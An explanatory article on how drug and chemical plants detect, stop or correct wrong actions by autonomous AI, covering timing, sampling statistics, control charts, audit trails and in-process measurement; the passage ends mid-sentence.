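# Real-time and after-the-fact oversight of autonomous AI in safety-critical production

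## What the AI does in a plant, and when a check can still help

Oversight of autonomous AI in safety-critical production is the practice of finding, stopping or correcting wrong actions by AI systems in plants where an error can injure people, typically drug factories and chemical plants. An AI system is autonomous if its output changes the process or its records without a person making each decision. Manufacturers can check the product, the records or the AI's outputs after an action has taken effect (after-the-fact review), or install a check that stops or corrects the action while its harm is still preventable (real-time control). Drug makers tested finished tablets and chemical plants had automatic shutdowns long before either used AI. It remains an open question which wrong actions by an AI can safely wait for review.

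### The plant around the AI

Medicine makers work under good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally backed rules for making medicines consistently and to specification. In a GMP plant, a control system runs the equipment. Sensors measure weights, temperatures and flows, and controllers compare the readings with targets and adjust motors and valves to reduce any difference. Operators watch the screens and change the targets when needed.

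Alongside the control system, the plant keeps records, which are now mostly electronic. A master production record specifies the ingredients, quantities, order of steps and limits for making the product. Staff and machines fill in a copy for each batch as they work, and the completed batch record is the main evidence of what happened.

The quality unit is the part of the manufacturer with authority to approve or reject procedures, materials and batches. Its last decision on a batch is batch release, which allows the finished goods to go to patients or customers. Until then the goods stay under the manufacturer's control, so the effects of a wrong action inside the plant do not usually reach a patient at once. That delay is the main argument for after-the-fact review.

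### Four roles for AI

AI can enter this setting by drafting documents, classifying product, recommending an adjustment or making the adjustment.

AI drafting has already gone wrong, though it looks like the most harmless use. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs that used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records without adequately reviewing them. The firm also shipped drugs without process validation, that is, without first showing that its process reliably yields good product. When inspectors raised this, the owner replied that she had not known of the legal requirement because the AI agent had never told her. The firm had many other problems, including untested ingredients and insects in the building, so the case is weak evidence about AI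 drafting in well-run plants. It does show how a text error can turn into a manufacturing error when nobody qualified reads the text.

In classification, the AI sorts products. In visual inspection, for example, a camera photographs each filled syringe or vial, a model labels it good or defective, and the line ejects the defective ones. *Dynamic AI-Enabled Computerized Systems for GMP Usage* (Müller, Keine and colleagues, 2026) names visual inspection as a use in which regulated plants already give AI more autonomy.

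The same article illustrates the third role with a line that moulds plastic syringes around the clock, where the moulds wear and the raw material varies from supplier to supplier. Models read hundreds of fast-changing machine signals and propose new settings. If the proposed settings are within ranges the manufacturer has validated, the software sends them to a person who accepts or refuses them. This is a human-in-the-loop arrangement because the person makes the decision, with the AI's proposal as an input.

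The software on the syringe line has a second mode, in which it writes the new settings directly to the machine controller and they take effect immediately. The model and the proposal are the same as before, but the change in routing means the AI now makes the adjustment instead of recommending it.

The longest public record of AI in this fourth role comes from a chemical plant. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators had been setting two of its valves by hand because the conventional control software could not cope with disturbances such as changes in the weather. Yokogawa, which sells control systems, trained a program by trial and error on a simulator of the plant. At first, operators typed the program's suggested valve positions into the control system themselves.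 The program then drove the valves directly for 35 days in January and February 2022. A staff member recalled operators phoning during those weeks to ask whether they could switch the AI off, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. As a fallback, the plant has separate safety instrumentation and can return to ordinary control at any time.

### From command to response

One example is a continuous tablet line, where powder enters at one end and tablets leave at the other without a break. Older plants make tablets one step at a time, in large lots. *Impact of Vertical Blender Unit Parameters on Subsequent Process Parameters* describes a continuous line at Pfizer's site in Freiburg, Germany. Feeders push each powder out of a hopper with rotating screws and measure the flow by how fast the hopper loses weight. A blender then mixes the powders. Just ahead of the tablet press,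 a near-infrared probe measures the blend's composition from the light the powder reflects. The press then compresses the blend into tablets.

ISPE's *Continuous Oral Solid Dosage in the Field*, from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, gives 25 kilograms an hour as the output of such a line. With tablets of 250 milligrams that is 100,000 tablets an hour, or about 28 a second. It is a modest rate: according to CRB's *Oral solid dose tablets on a continuous manufacturing line*, an engineering firm's account, Janssen runs lines at 25 to more than 100 kilograms an hour. Now suppose that an AI adjusts the feeders on this line, and that it wrongly sets the drug feeder 20% too fast. The error passes through five stages:

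1. Command: the AI writes the wrong target to the feeder.
2. Physical effect: the screws speed up and surplus drug enters the blender, where it mixes with powder already inside. The tablets become stronger gradually.
3. Detection: a sensor, a laboratory test or a person picks up the deviation.
4. Decision: an automatic rule or a person settles what to do about it.
5. Response: the feeder returns to its proper rate and the line discards the affected tablets.

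Time to harm is the time from the wrong action to the point after which its harm can no longer be prevented. If detection time runs from the moment of the command, a check can help only when

detection time + decision time + response time < time to harm.

Time to harm is similar to what safety engineers call process safety time, which they define in slightly different ways. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from the industry body EEMUA, counts from the failure to the hazardous event. *The Importance of Time*, from Analog Devices, quotes a definition from the international standard IEC 61508 that stops earlier, at the time by which the protective action must be complete. Time to harm follows the stricter IEC definition, because a valve that finishes closing just as the vessel bursts is too late to prevent the harm.

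The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q13 on continuous manufacturing of drug substances and drug products* (2023) gives figures for feeder errors on a line similar to the tablet line. A 20% error lasting less than 90 seconds leaves the blend between 90% and 110% of the labelled drug content, because the blender dilutes the surplus. At 300 seconds, the blend goes above 110%. The guideline's example sets the tolerance at 80 seconds, which leaves a little margin. These figures apply to one formulation on one set of equipment, and another line would need its own.

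The plant has ninety seconds to save the product, but much longer to prevent harm to patients. If it knows which tablets are too strong and still holds them, it can throw them away hours later and nobody is hurt. But waiting longer can mean discarding more tablets. In the guideline's example, the tablets go on to a coating machine that takes an hour's production at a time, here 100,000 tablets. Once they are mixed in the coater, the plant can no longer use production time to pick out the tablets from one bad minute, and it would probably have to reject the whole load. After release, the plant can only recall the tablets, and some patients may already have taken them.

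The guideline includes a more awkward case, in which the feeder repeatedly runs 20% fast for 40 seconds and recovers within a short period. Each spike is within tolerance, but the blender cannot smooth out so many, and the blend goes out of specification. If an AI adjusts feeders continually, a check that judges each command alone could pass every one. In such a case, the time in which a check can still help has to be measured for the series of actions as a whole.

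### An hour can be early or late

"Real time" has no fixed length. Suppose an AI lets a warehouse of finished tablets get a few degrees too warm. A room full of cartons warms slowly, most tablets tolerate a short period of excess heat, and the stock is still on the shelves when someone reads the temperature log. An hourly check is therefore likely to count fully as real-time control for that error.

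In a chemical reactor the same check may be useless. On December 19, 2007, T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, was making its 175th batch of a manganese compound. According to *Explosion at T2 Laboratories*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), the operator had a colleague phone the owners at 1:23 pm to report a cooling problem and ask them to return to the site. The reactor burst ten minutes later, killing four people, including one of the owners. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2009) attributed the explosion to a runaway reaction, one that heats itself faster than the plant can cool it, probably caused by an inadequate cooling system.

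No AI was involved at T2, but the stages are easy to see. The operator detected the trouble, but much of the remaining time then went on deciding what to do, while the owners travelled back and one joined the operator in the control room. The ten minutes are only a rough guide to the time to harm, because cooling must have begun to fail before the phone call and the reaction probably passed the point of no return before the vessel burst. A timely response can also be too weak. Processing Magazine's *Chemical Safety Board finds runaway reaction caused Louisville reactor explosion* reports that in the fatal 2024 explosion at a food-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, the pressure-relief systems could not handle the pressure that built up.

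### Reversibility and detectability

Which check will work depends on reversibility as well as speed. Reversibility is the degree to which a plant can undo an action or withdraw the affected material before it reaches anyone. The plant cannot unmix an overdosed blend, but it can discard the blend before it reaches patients, so the feeder error is reversible in this sense. A runaway reaction becomes irreversible at some point before the vessel fails, so a check has to act before that point.

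Detectability is the degree to which an error leaves a trace an available instrument or reader will pick up in time. It can change from minute to minute on the same machine. While a feeder's hopper refills, its weight no longer shows how much powder is leaving, so the feeder runs by volume and a wrong rate is harder to see. Detectability also depends on who is looking. The documents at Purolea were easy to correct and there was time to do so, but the gap in the firm's knowledge was an omission, so a reader who did not already know about process validation would have seen nothing wrong.

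A long time to harm may not help if the error is hard to detect. A batch from the tablet line may wait days for release, but if a few thousand of the 2.4 million tablets that the line makes in a day are overdosed, a small laboratory sample can easily miss them.

### How far plants have moved from advice to action

Published accounts from 2025 and 2026 suggest that most AI in medicines manufacturing still advises. In an August 2026 interview, Pharmaceutical Online's *Implementing AI Solutions In GMP While Managing Risk*, Arif Azad, a director of engineering validation at Pfizer, discussed AI that drafts documents, reviews batch records and flags equipment drift. For routine use, he recommended starting with software that drafts or flags while a qualified person decides, though he did not report how many plants work this way. He added that "real time should not mean autonomous or undocumented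 decision-making." Müller and colleagues likewise report that few regulated plants have adopted models that keep retraining during use, mainly because companies worry about updates that no person has verified.

Surveys give conflicting pictures of how widely drug makers use AI. MasterControl, which sells software to them, claims in *The Connectivity Crisis Blocking AI Deployment in Pharma Manufacturing* that 94% of pharmaceutical manufacturers have adopted AI tools, and in *Why 69% of Pharma Companies Are Stuck Piloting AI* (2026) that 69% cannot get beyond pilot projects. Both can be true if owning a tool counts as adoption. The research firm GlobalData surveyed 157 professionals and found that 34% worked in organisations that had implemented AI for specific functions, and another 25% in organisations at the pilot stage, according to Indian Pharma Post's *AI moves from experimentation to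 enterprise tool across pharma value chain*. The survey covered the whole industry, including drug discovery and medical writing, so it is weak evidence about the factory floor. KPMG declares the era of experimentation over in its brochure *AI in action for life sciences*, which looks premature for manufacturing given the pilot figures.

Few cases of AI acting on a process are documented, and the evidence comes largely from people with a stake in the result. On the syringe line, Müller and colleagues report 5% more output and 30% less variation between shifts. They do not give separate results for periods when a person accepted each change and periods when the software wrote settings itself. The line also kept its existing inspection of every syringe, which limits the harm a bad setting could do to a patient. Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS Materials, which owns the Yokkaichi plant, announced formal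 adoption of the valve-control program after almost a year of operation. Yokogawa later described the program as in routine use, with 40% less steam. This is sustained control by an AI, but it covers only two valves on one column, and the plant does not make medicines.

Some of the work described in the same accounts is still only planned. The Yokkaichi staff hope to hold the liquid level in the column to within 2%, compared with 5% now. They also hope to extend the method to a polymerisation plant, which they expect to be difficult. Müller and colleagues leave the last stage of their scheme, a fully closed retraining loop, for further investigation.

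## What testing and record review can find afterwards

Before a batch of medicine leaves the plant, the quality unit looks at laboratory results from a sample of the product and at the records of how the plant made it. US regulations, quoted in the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2004 guidance on sterile drugs, require a laboratory to find that each batch meets its final specifications, including the identity and strength of each active ingredient. They also require the quality unit to review and approve all production and control records. Both steps come before release, so the quality unit can still reject the whole batch, though it can seldom repair one.

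### Tests, records and investigations

A finished-product test measures a few properties of a small number of units. A chemist may dissolve some tablets and measure how much drug they contain, which takes hours once the sample reaches the laboratory. Microbiological tests take longer. To test an injectable drug for sterility, a laboratory puts the contents of some units into a nutrient medium and waits for microbes to grow. *Sterility Testing*, a page from the supplier Sigma-Aldrich, gives 14 days as the standard wait, with faster methods gaining acceptance for products with a short shelf life, such as cell therapies.

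Batch record review covers the whole batch, but reviewers see only what people and machines recorded at the time. They compare the entries with approved limits and look for missing steps. They also check the yield, which is the amount of product made as a percentage of the theoretical maximum, and must explain any figure outside the limits set in the master production record. The yield check can miss brief errors. If a feeder on the tablet line runs 20% fast for 90 seconds, the surplus equals 18 seconds' worth of drug, or about 0.02% of what the line uses in a day. That is too little to show in the yield, though the same error lasting all day would be hard to overlook.

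The review also doesn't check whether the approved procedures are correct. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) gives the example of a manufacturing execution system, the software that guides operators through a batch and stores the record. A firm can show that this software works as specified and still have a master record with wrong calculations. If an AI drafts a master record with a wrong limit and a person approves it without reading it, as happened with AI-written documents at Purolea, every later batch within that limit will look correct on review.

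An electronic record has an audit trail, a secure, time-stamped log that the computer generates. A reviewer can use it to reconstruct who created, changed or deleted the record. The 2018 guidance gives the example of liquid chromatography, a common way of measuring drug content. The audit trail for a chromatography run should include the user's name, the date and time of the run, the settings that turned the raw signal into a result, and details of any reprocessing. The firm should also document a reason for the reprocessing. Audit trails can also capture attempts to log in or to rename and delete files. A reviewer can use such a trail to find a result that somebody recalculated until it passed.

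Sidley's *US FDA Issues Final Guidance in Response to Continued Lapses* (2018) explains that if a regulation requires a check of the data before batch release, the associated audit trail needs checking then too. Where no regulation sets the timing, the manufacturer decides how often to check based on its knowledge of the process and a risk assessment, according to GMP News' *FDA Data Integrity and Compliance with CGMP Guidance for Industry finalised*. A change that an AI makes may therefore go unread in the trail until the batch comes up for release.

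When a test or review finds a departure from an approved limit or procedure, the plant opens a deviation investigation. Staff look for the cause, then take corrective and preventive action (CAPA) to fix what went wrong and keep it from recurring. The investigation draws on everything the plant kept, including other batches and maintenance logs, and can continue for as long as the cause is unknown. It can determine what happens to a batch the plant still holds, but it mainly affects future batches. The plant cannot simply discard an awkward test result. FDA guidance calls for a documented, scientifically sound reason, and the original result stays in the record that goes to the quality unit.

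### How much a sample can miss

Suppose a fraction *p* of the units in a large lot are defective. A unit drawn at random is good with probability 1 − *p*. If the laboratory draws *n* units independently, all of them are good with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one defective unit is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A sterility test typically uses 20 units. If 1% of the units in a lot are contaminated, the chance of a clean sample is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so the test catches the contamination only about 18% of the time. Prince, in *USP Sterility Test*, reaches practically the same figure with a slightly different approximation. To have a 95% chance of catching the contamination, the laboratory would need to test 299 units, because 0.99ⁿ falls to 0.05 at *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07. If a small fraction *p* of the units is contaminated, a 95% chance requires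 about 3/*p* units.

| Share of units contaminated | Chance that 20 units include one | Units needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 29,956 |

The FDA illustrates this with a lot of 10,000 units, as American Pharmaceutical Review's *How Much Sterility Assurance is Enough?* recounts. If 0.1% of the lot, or ten units, is contaminated, the lot has a 98% chance of passing. For 95% confidence, about 2,600 units would have to be tested, somewhat fewer than the table's figure because the sample is no longer small compared with the lot. The test would destroy all of them, about a quarter of the lot.

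Destructive testing cannot cover every unit because it would leave none to sell. BioPharm International's *Addressing Limitations of Sterility Testing* (2022) adds that even testing the whole batch would not prove sterility, because some microbes do not grow under the test conditions. To account for this in the formula, *p* becomes *ps*, where *s* is the probability that the test recognises a contaminated unit. If *s* is one half, the chance of catching 1% contamination by testing 20 units drops from 18% to under 10%.

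The formula also assumes that the sample is random, which may not be possible on a production line. If 2,400 of a day's 2.4 million tablets (0.1%) are overdosed, thirty tablets drawn at random from the whole day would include at least one of them about 3% of the time. But a feeder fault produces its bad tablets together, in this case within about 86 seconds. If an operator takes samples once an hour, the chance of sampling during those 86 seconds is 86 in 3,600, or 2.4%. The operator can raise this chance by sampling more often, but hardly by taking more tablets each time.

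When failures are too rare for sampling to be practical, evidence about the process can sometimes replace product tests, as it can in sterilisation. For an injectable sterilised by steam in its final container, USP's *Sterilization and Sterility Assurance of Compendial Articles*, from the body that publishes US drug standards, puts the accepted chance of a surviving microbe at less than one in a million. Confirming that by sampling would mean testing about three million units. Manufacturers can instead release such products on evidence from the sterilising process, without a sterility test. This is called parametric release, and according to Fierce Pharma's *Guidance tells how to skip the sterility test*, the FDA holds that it can give more assurance than the test.

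A record can be better evidence than a product test, provided that the manufacturer has already shown how the recorded conditions affect the product. If an AI changed the sterilising cycle beyond the conditions the manufacturer had tested, the record would no longer be good evidence that the product was sterile. Many biological drugs cannot withstand heat sterilisation, so their makers have to keep microbes out during filling, since no later step removes them.

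### Why the space programme stopped relying on end-product tests

Food makers had the same problem in the early 1960s, when Pillsbury was developing meals for astronauts with NASA and the US Army's laboratories at Natick. Food poisoning in a spacecraft could be fatal, so NASA's Paul Lachance set strict limits on microbes. NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* says that early in the Gemini missions, his team tested finished food thoroughly and destroyed batch after batch when it found irregularities. Food Safety Magazine reports that manufacturers had to test so much food to be sure it was safe that little was left to eat. Howard Bauman, the microbiologist who led Pillsbury's work, said years later in an interview quoted by Pest Management Professional that the usual quality checks could not guarantee safe food.

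Apollo's managers required contractors to find and control possible points of failure in every critical system, including food. Lachance and Bauman adopted the method, which came partly from a military procedure for analysing how equipment fails. They looked for each point in production where a hazard could enter, worked out how to prevent or remove it there, and measured frequently at those points. NASA also required them to keep meticulous records. This approach became hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP).

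Pillsbury presented HACCP publicly in 1971, but the food industry was slow to adopt it. Two deaths from botulism in canned soup that summer led canners to ask for regulation, and rules for low-acid canned food followed in 1973. Meat, poultry, seafood and juice came under HACCP rules only after an outbreak of *E. coli* in 1993. It is hard to measure how much illness HACCP has prevented because, as an FDA adviser told NASA, health authorities became better at detecting outbreaks while industry became better at preventing them.

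The FDA took a similar position on drug manufacturing in a 2008 draft of its process validation guidance. The draft states that testing during and at the end of production cannot by itself adequately assure quality, and that manufacturers have to build quality in at each step.

HACCP works only where a plant has a step that controls the hazard. *HACCP Is Dead*, a critical account from the Institute of Food Technologists, recalls that the space programme left out foods for which it could find no adequate control point. Food companies selling to the public cannot always do that, but a plant considering AI can usually withhold a dangerous command from the AI if it finds no point at which it could catch that command in time. Listing the hazards is harder, because a manufacturer may not know beforehand all the ways a model can be wrong, whereas Bauman's team knew roughly which microbes it was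 looking for.

### What a plant makes while it waits

Delay has its own arithmetic. If a fault persists until somebody stops it, the amount of product at risk, here called exposure, is

exposure = production rate × total delay,

where total delay is the sum of detection, decision and response times. The tablet line makes 100,000 tablets an hour. If a laboratory result arrives 24 hours after the fault begins and someone acts on it at once, the line has made 2.4 million tablets in the meantime. Some of them may be fine, but until the plant can tell which, it has to hold them all.

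Detection usually accounts for most of the delay. It includes the wait for the next sample, the trip to the laboratory, the queue, the analysis and the time before somebody reads the result. Sampling every hour instead of every four hours shortens only the wait for the next sample. Cutting the decision time from an hour to a minute saves fewer than 100,000 tablets out of more than two million. Continuous lines measure the powder inside the line because this removes most of the laboratory delay.

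When a test is slow, several lots can be at risk at once. A plant that fills one 10,000-unit lot of an injectable each day will have filled 14 more lots by the time the sterility result for the first one arrives. If the first lot fails because of a fault in the filling line, all 15 are suspect.

If the total delay is shorter than the time the plant holds its product, every suspect unit is still in the warehouse and none has reached patients. If it is longer, the amount shipped is the production rate multiplied by the difference between the two. For example, if the tablet line runs continuously, each tablet is held for ten days and a fault takes 30 days to show, the plant has shipped 20 days' output, or 48 million tablets. The formula is of little use for a runaway reaction, because a single event does all the harm.

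### Slow drift

One laboratory result is often not enough to reveal the fault, contrary to the assumption in the 24-hour case, because an AI that keeps adjusting a process can move it off target by less than the ordinary scatter of the measurements.

Plants watch for such shifts with control charts. The oldest kind, the Shewhart chart, plots each measurement against limits, usually three standard deviations (a measure of the ordinary scatter) either side of the target. A point outside the limits raises an alarm. The run length is the number of measurements up to the alarm. A good chart has a long average run length while the process is on target, so that false alarms are rare, and a short one after a real shift.

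If measurements on a Shewhart chart are independent and normally distributed, a point has a 0.27% probability of falling outside the limits while the process is on target. A false alarm therefore comes on average once in 1/0.0027, or about 370, measurements. If the mean then moves up by one standard deviation, the upper limit is only two standard deviations from the new mean, and the probability rises to about 2.28%. The chart then takes an average of 1/0.0228, or about 44, measurements to raise the alarm, but about one such shift in ten would still be undetected after 100 measurements.

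The Shewhart chart is slow because it judges each point alone. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the statistical methods, describes this as a loss of information and notes that a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, gains most when the change is small. The CUSUM keeps a running total of the evidence:

*C*ₙ = max(0, *C*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ − *k*).

Here *x*ₙ is the latest deviation above target in standard deviations, and *k* is an allowance, normally half the size of the shift to be detected. While the process is on target, the allowance pulls the total back towards zero, but never below it. After an upward shift, the deviations outweigh the allowance and the total climbs until it passes a threshold, *h*. A second total, calculated the same way from deviations below target, detects downward shifts.

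In the university course *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) simulates ten samples from a process on target, then ten after a small upward shift. No point crosses the Shewhart limits. The CUSUM, a running total, passes its threshold at the 13th sample, the third after the shift, partly because chance had already pushed the total up a little. The chart also estimates the start of the change as the sample after the total last stood at zero. In this run that is the eighth sample, three too early, so it makes sense for an investigator to check some records on either side of the estimate.

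SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, compares how quickly charts with the same rate of false alarms detect a shift of one standard deviation. On average, the Shewhart chart needs 43.89 measurements and the CUSUM needs 9.93. Suppose the tablet line measures drug content once an hour and gets each result 24 hours later. The Shewhart chart would raise the alarm about 68 hours after the shift, when the line has made 6.8 million tablets. The CUSUM would raise it after about 34 hours and 3.4 million tablets. Most of the CUSUM's delay is the 24-hour wait for the laboratory result.

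These figures somewhat overstate how well both charts perform. They are calculated for a shift that happens just as charting begins. A shift in mid-production requires a different measure, which *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) calls the conditional expected delay. The figures also depend on each measurement being independent of the last, which is seldom true of readings taken close together on a production line. In an example by Bourazas, a moderate positive correlation between successive readings cuts the average time between false alarms from 200 measurements to 38. Staff would probably start to ignore a chart that gave a false alarm every few hours. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the previous ones and chart the prediction errors.

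Not every small shift needs an alarm. If a process runs well within its specification, a shift of one standard deviation may leave every tablet acceptable. SigmaXL cites two statisticians, Woodall and Faltin, who recommend a larger allowance for this reason, so that the chart reacts to shifts of practical importance. The danger is that an AI may keep shifting the process in the same direction.

### Faults that leave the records in good order

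Charts and reviews depend on something looking wrong. *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate*, a Pharmaceutical Online column by the consultant Kayla Britt, describes an error in which everything looks normal. An AI agent reads completed batch records and passes only the exceptions to quality staff. It checks one process limit against a current, approved document for a different strength of the product. The result is outside the correct limit but within the one the agent used, so the agent flags nothing and the quality unit approves the record. Every document is genuine, so a person would have to notice that the batch record and the limit document were for different strengths.

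A similar fault can arise when an AI controls the drug feeder using a probe that reads 3% low. The AI raises the feed until the probe shows the target, so the tablets come out about 3% too strong while the batch record shows steady on-target readings. Reviewing the record more carefully would not help, because the readings came from the faulty probe. A laboratory test of the tablets uses a different instrument and can reveal the error, though perhaps only after many batches if the error is small.

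The number of records also makes review difficult. An AI that adjusts one feeder every ten seconds makes 8,640 changes a day, which would take a person 144 hours to read at a minute each. Plants can have software do the first reading. *AI Needs Human Oversight To Better GMP Documentation* (Anderson, 2026) reports on a Pharmaceutical Online discussion in which Piyush Modi of the drug maker Amneal said that AI could find trends in minutes or hours where people now go through hundreds or thousands of pages. In the audience poll, only 16% said that their organisation used AI or automation in GMP documentation with formal governance and human review, so there is not yet much experience to judge by.

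Review by exception saves time because people no longer read the records that the software passes, but those records contain any errors it misses. To estimate how many it misses, the quality unit has to read a random sample of passed records in full. By the same sampling formula as before, if 1% of the passed records contain a missed error, reading 20 gives only an 18% chance of finding at least one of them. Reading 299 gives a 95% chance, assuming that the reader spots every error, but people checking mostly correct work miss some.

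Conventional audit trails also omit most of what an investigator needs to know about a model. A trail may show, for example, that a setting went from 10.0 to 10.4 at 14:32 and which account made the change. If the AI used an operator's login, the change appears under the operator's name. To find out why the setting changed, an investigator needs the model version, the inputs it received at that moment and its output before any later software altered it. Staff can then rerun the model to see whether the error returns, provided the model always gives the same output for the same input. Otherwise, a rerun may give a different result, and the stored output is the only reliable evidence of what the AI did.

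*Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) recommends logging every decision, override and feedback message that passes between people and the AI. It also recommends software that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, which can help an investigator identify a suspicious sensor. But this software describes how the model behaves, often approximately, and cannot show that the model was right to rely on that input.

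A manufacturer that installs the same model on four tablet lines may also get the same error on all four, and a 24-hour delay then puts 9.6 million tablets at risk instead of 2.4 million. Different human operators make different mistakes, so one shift's error tends to stand out against the next shift's work, but comparing the four lines will not reveal an error they share. If the error was there from the start, comparison with past data will not reveal it either, because the manufacturer calculated its normal range from faulty data. Britt makes a related point that defects in the data an AI system inherits can pass for chance variation.

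### What only later review can do

Despite these limits, some of the work can only be done afterwards, and finding a cause is the clearest example. An automatic shutdown can stop a line within seconds, but someone still has to find out why it tripped before the line can safely restart.

Finding the cause of a failure is harder with an AI. Ordinary CAPA assumes that a failure has one main cause and should be fixed where that cause lies. Britt argues that this assumption often fails for systems that can give different outputs for the same input. She proposes that, before the system goes live, the manufacturer check the data the system will inherit and measure its baseline failure rates in normal use, by type of failure and class of input. After a failure, investigators would first look for a defect they can locate in one part of the system, which includes the software around the model and the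 people who use it. They would attribute the failure to the model's intrinsic variation only after ruling out such a defect.

The two findings call for different remedies. In the wrong-strength case, investigators would probably find that the agent had received the wrong document, and retraining the model would not help. The fix is to tie each batch record to the limits for its own product. If the agent sometimes misread the right document, at about the rate found in validation, there might be no single part to repair. The manufacturer would then have to add an independent check, accept the error rate, or take the task away from the AI. Britt's company publishes the classification behind this scheme, so she is not a neutral judge of it, but the distinction is useful because without it a plant could keep "correcting" random errors one by one.

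The baseline also lets quality staff detect model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as materials, equipment or products come to differ from those in the model's training data. Bourazas gives a version of the CUSUM for counts of errors. Suppose staff fully recheck 100 AI-reviewed records a week, the validated error rate is 1%, and they want to know if it doubles. The allowance is 1.44 errors a week, so a week with two or more errors raises the total and a week with one or none lowers it. After a doubling, the total rises by only about 0.56 a week on average, so with a threshold of 4 the alarm takes more than a month. Rechecking more records would shorten this, but any chart still needs people, or some other independent source, to establish the right answers.

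Comparisons over many batches can reveal patterns that no single result shows. In its 2004 guidance, the FDA asks quality units to follow microbiological trends over periods from a day to a quarter and longer, and to break the data down by location, shift, room and operator, because averages can hide a local problem. It mentions cases where such trends revealed microbes moving into the filling room from less controlled areas. For an AI, it would be natural to break the data down by model version and raw material supplier as well. US rules also require manufacturers to evaluate the records of each product at least once a year. The modern form of this review is continued verification of a running process, but Romero-Obon and colleagues cite estimates that about 20% of manufacturers have no formal scheme for it. They also warn that periodic sampling can miss subtle shifts.

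Records can also establish who was responsible by showing who approved the model for the task, who changed its limits and who ignored a warning. In the discussion that Anderson reports, both panellists said that people are accountable if AI overlooks a serious problem with data during an inspection. In practice, holding people accountable depends on an audit trail that records the AI's actions separately from theirs.

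Later review can also correct errors in the faster checks. A probe that reads 3% low will keep causing wrong adjustments to the line, and an automatic limit set in the wrong place will keep passing bad material. Staff can find these errors by comparing the line's instrument records with later laboratory results, then recalibrate the probe and move the limit. They can also review false alarms and bad product that set off no alarm, and change the settings before the next batch.

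## Measuring and rejecting material during production

When a laboratory result takes 24 hours, the quality of 2.4 million tablets is unknown until it arrives. Drug makers can remove most of that delay with in-process control, measuring or testing material during production and using the result to adjust, hold or reject it. On a fast line, this works as real-time control only if the plant can also remove bad material before it mixes with the good.

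### Bringing the instrument to the line

FDA's *PAT* (2004), the guidance that set out the modern approach, sorts such measurements by where the sample goes. For an at-line measurement, an operator removes a sample and analyses it close to the process, perhaps on a bench beside the tablet press. For an on-line measurement, the equipment diverts some material to an instrument and may return it afterwards. An in-line instrument measures the material without removing it from the process. The near-infrared probe on the Freiburg tablet line works in-line, so nobody has to remove a sample and the reading is available almost at once.

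Process analytical technology (PAT) is a system for designing, analysing and controlling manufacturing through measurements taken during processing. The guidance warns that moving a laboratory method to the production line may not count as PAT, because the manufacturer also has to understand how the measured properties affect the product. It gives the example of a recipe that says "blend for 10 minutes". Raw materials that pass the same chemical tests can still differ physically, so one lot may need longer than another. Under PAT, blending ends when the powder reaches the desired state, and the manufacturer investigates if that takes unusually long or short.

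The FDA wrote the framework because drug makers were reluctant to change their processes, partly for fear of trouble with regulators. PAT is voluntary under the framework, which the FDA still lists as final guidance. PAT has since become closely tied to continuous manufacturing. The FDA's edition of the Q13 guideline describes it as well suited to continuous lines, where instruments can detect a disturbance as it happens and software can correct the process automatically. An AI that adjusts such a line depends on the same instruments.

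### Releasing a batch on process data

If a plant measures a property throughout production, it may not need to test the finished tablets for it. The 2004 framework called this real time release. The approach built on parametric release, which US makers of steam-sterilised drugs had used since 1985. It is now called real-time release testing, because regulators found that people confused the old name with batch release.

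According to FDA's *Q8, Q9, and Q10 Questions and Answers (R5)* (2026), a manufacturer can use real-time release testing for some properties of a batch and laboratory tests for the rest. If process data cover every critical property, the batch may need no end tests. The quality unit still reviews the results and manufacturing records before release, and the manufacturer must still monitor the product's stability in storage.

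The data can come from a surrogate, a property that the manufacturer has shown to correlate with the one in the specification. A surrogate would suit dissolution, since the usual test destroys the tablet. Romero-Obon and colleagues mention regression models that predict how a tablet will dissolve from measurements taken during production. They also say that such systems often have an operator check the output before anyone acts on it.

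When real-time results fail, a manufacturer cannot, in principle, release the batch just because a sample of finished tablets passes. It has to investigate the failure first. A probe can detect an 86-second run of bad tablets that a sample of thirty would nearly always miss, so a passing laboratory result would not show that the probe was wrong. If the probe breaks down, the manufacturer handles the breakdown as a deviation and can switch to an alternative proposed in its application, which may be end testing.

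*Blend Segregation in Tablets Manufacturing and Its Effect on Drug Content Uniformity*, a review of why powder mixtures separate, gives some evidence that in-line instruments detect changes that samples miss. In one study it describes, antihistamine tablets passed the US test for uniform drug content, but an in-line near-infrared instrument detected their strength rising after 30 minutes. The researchers thought that the denser, drug-coated particles were moving down through the hopper faster than the lighter filler. In another study, a probe in the feed frame, the part of the press that feeds powder into the dies, detected a similar rise near the end of a run, but the tablets were still acceptable. The instruments were good at finding trends, but neither study shows that they kept a harmful tablet from reaching a patient.

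### Deciding which tablets to reject

When a continuous production line makes bad material, a gate after the tablet press can send the affected tablets to waste while the line keeps running. Deciding when to open and close the gate is hard because the blender mixes powder that entered at different times.

Some grains leave a blender within seconds and others stay for minutes. Engineers describe this spread with a residence time distribution, which they first used for fluids. *Using Residence Time Distributions (RTDs) to Address the Traceability of Raw Materials* applies it to a prototype tablet line at Rutgers University. According to the standards body ASTM, thorough mixing turns a sudden change in what enters into a gradual change in what leaves. Its standard allows engineers to model such a process as one or more stirred tanks in a row.

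With a single tank, the mathematics is short. If material spends an average of *τ* seconds in the tank, then *t* seconds after a sudden change in the feed the output has made this fraction of the change:

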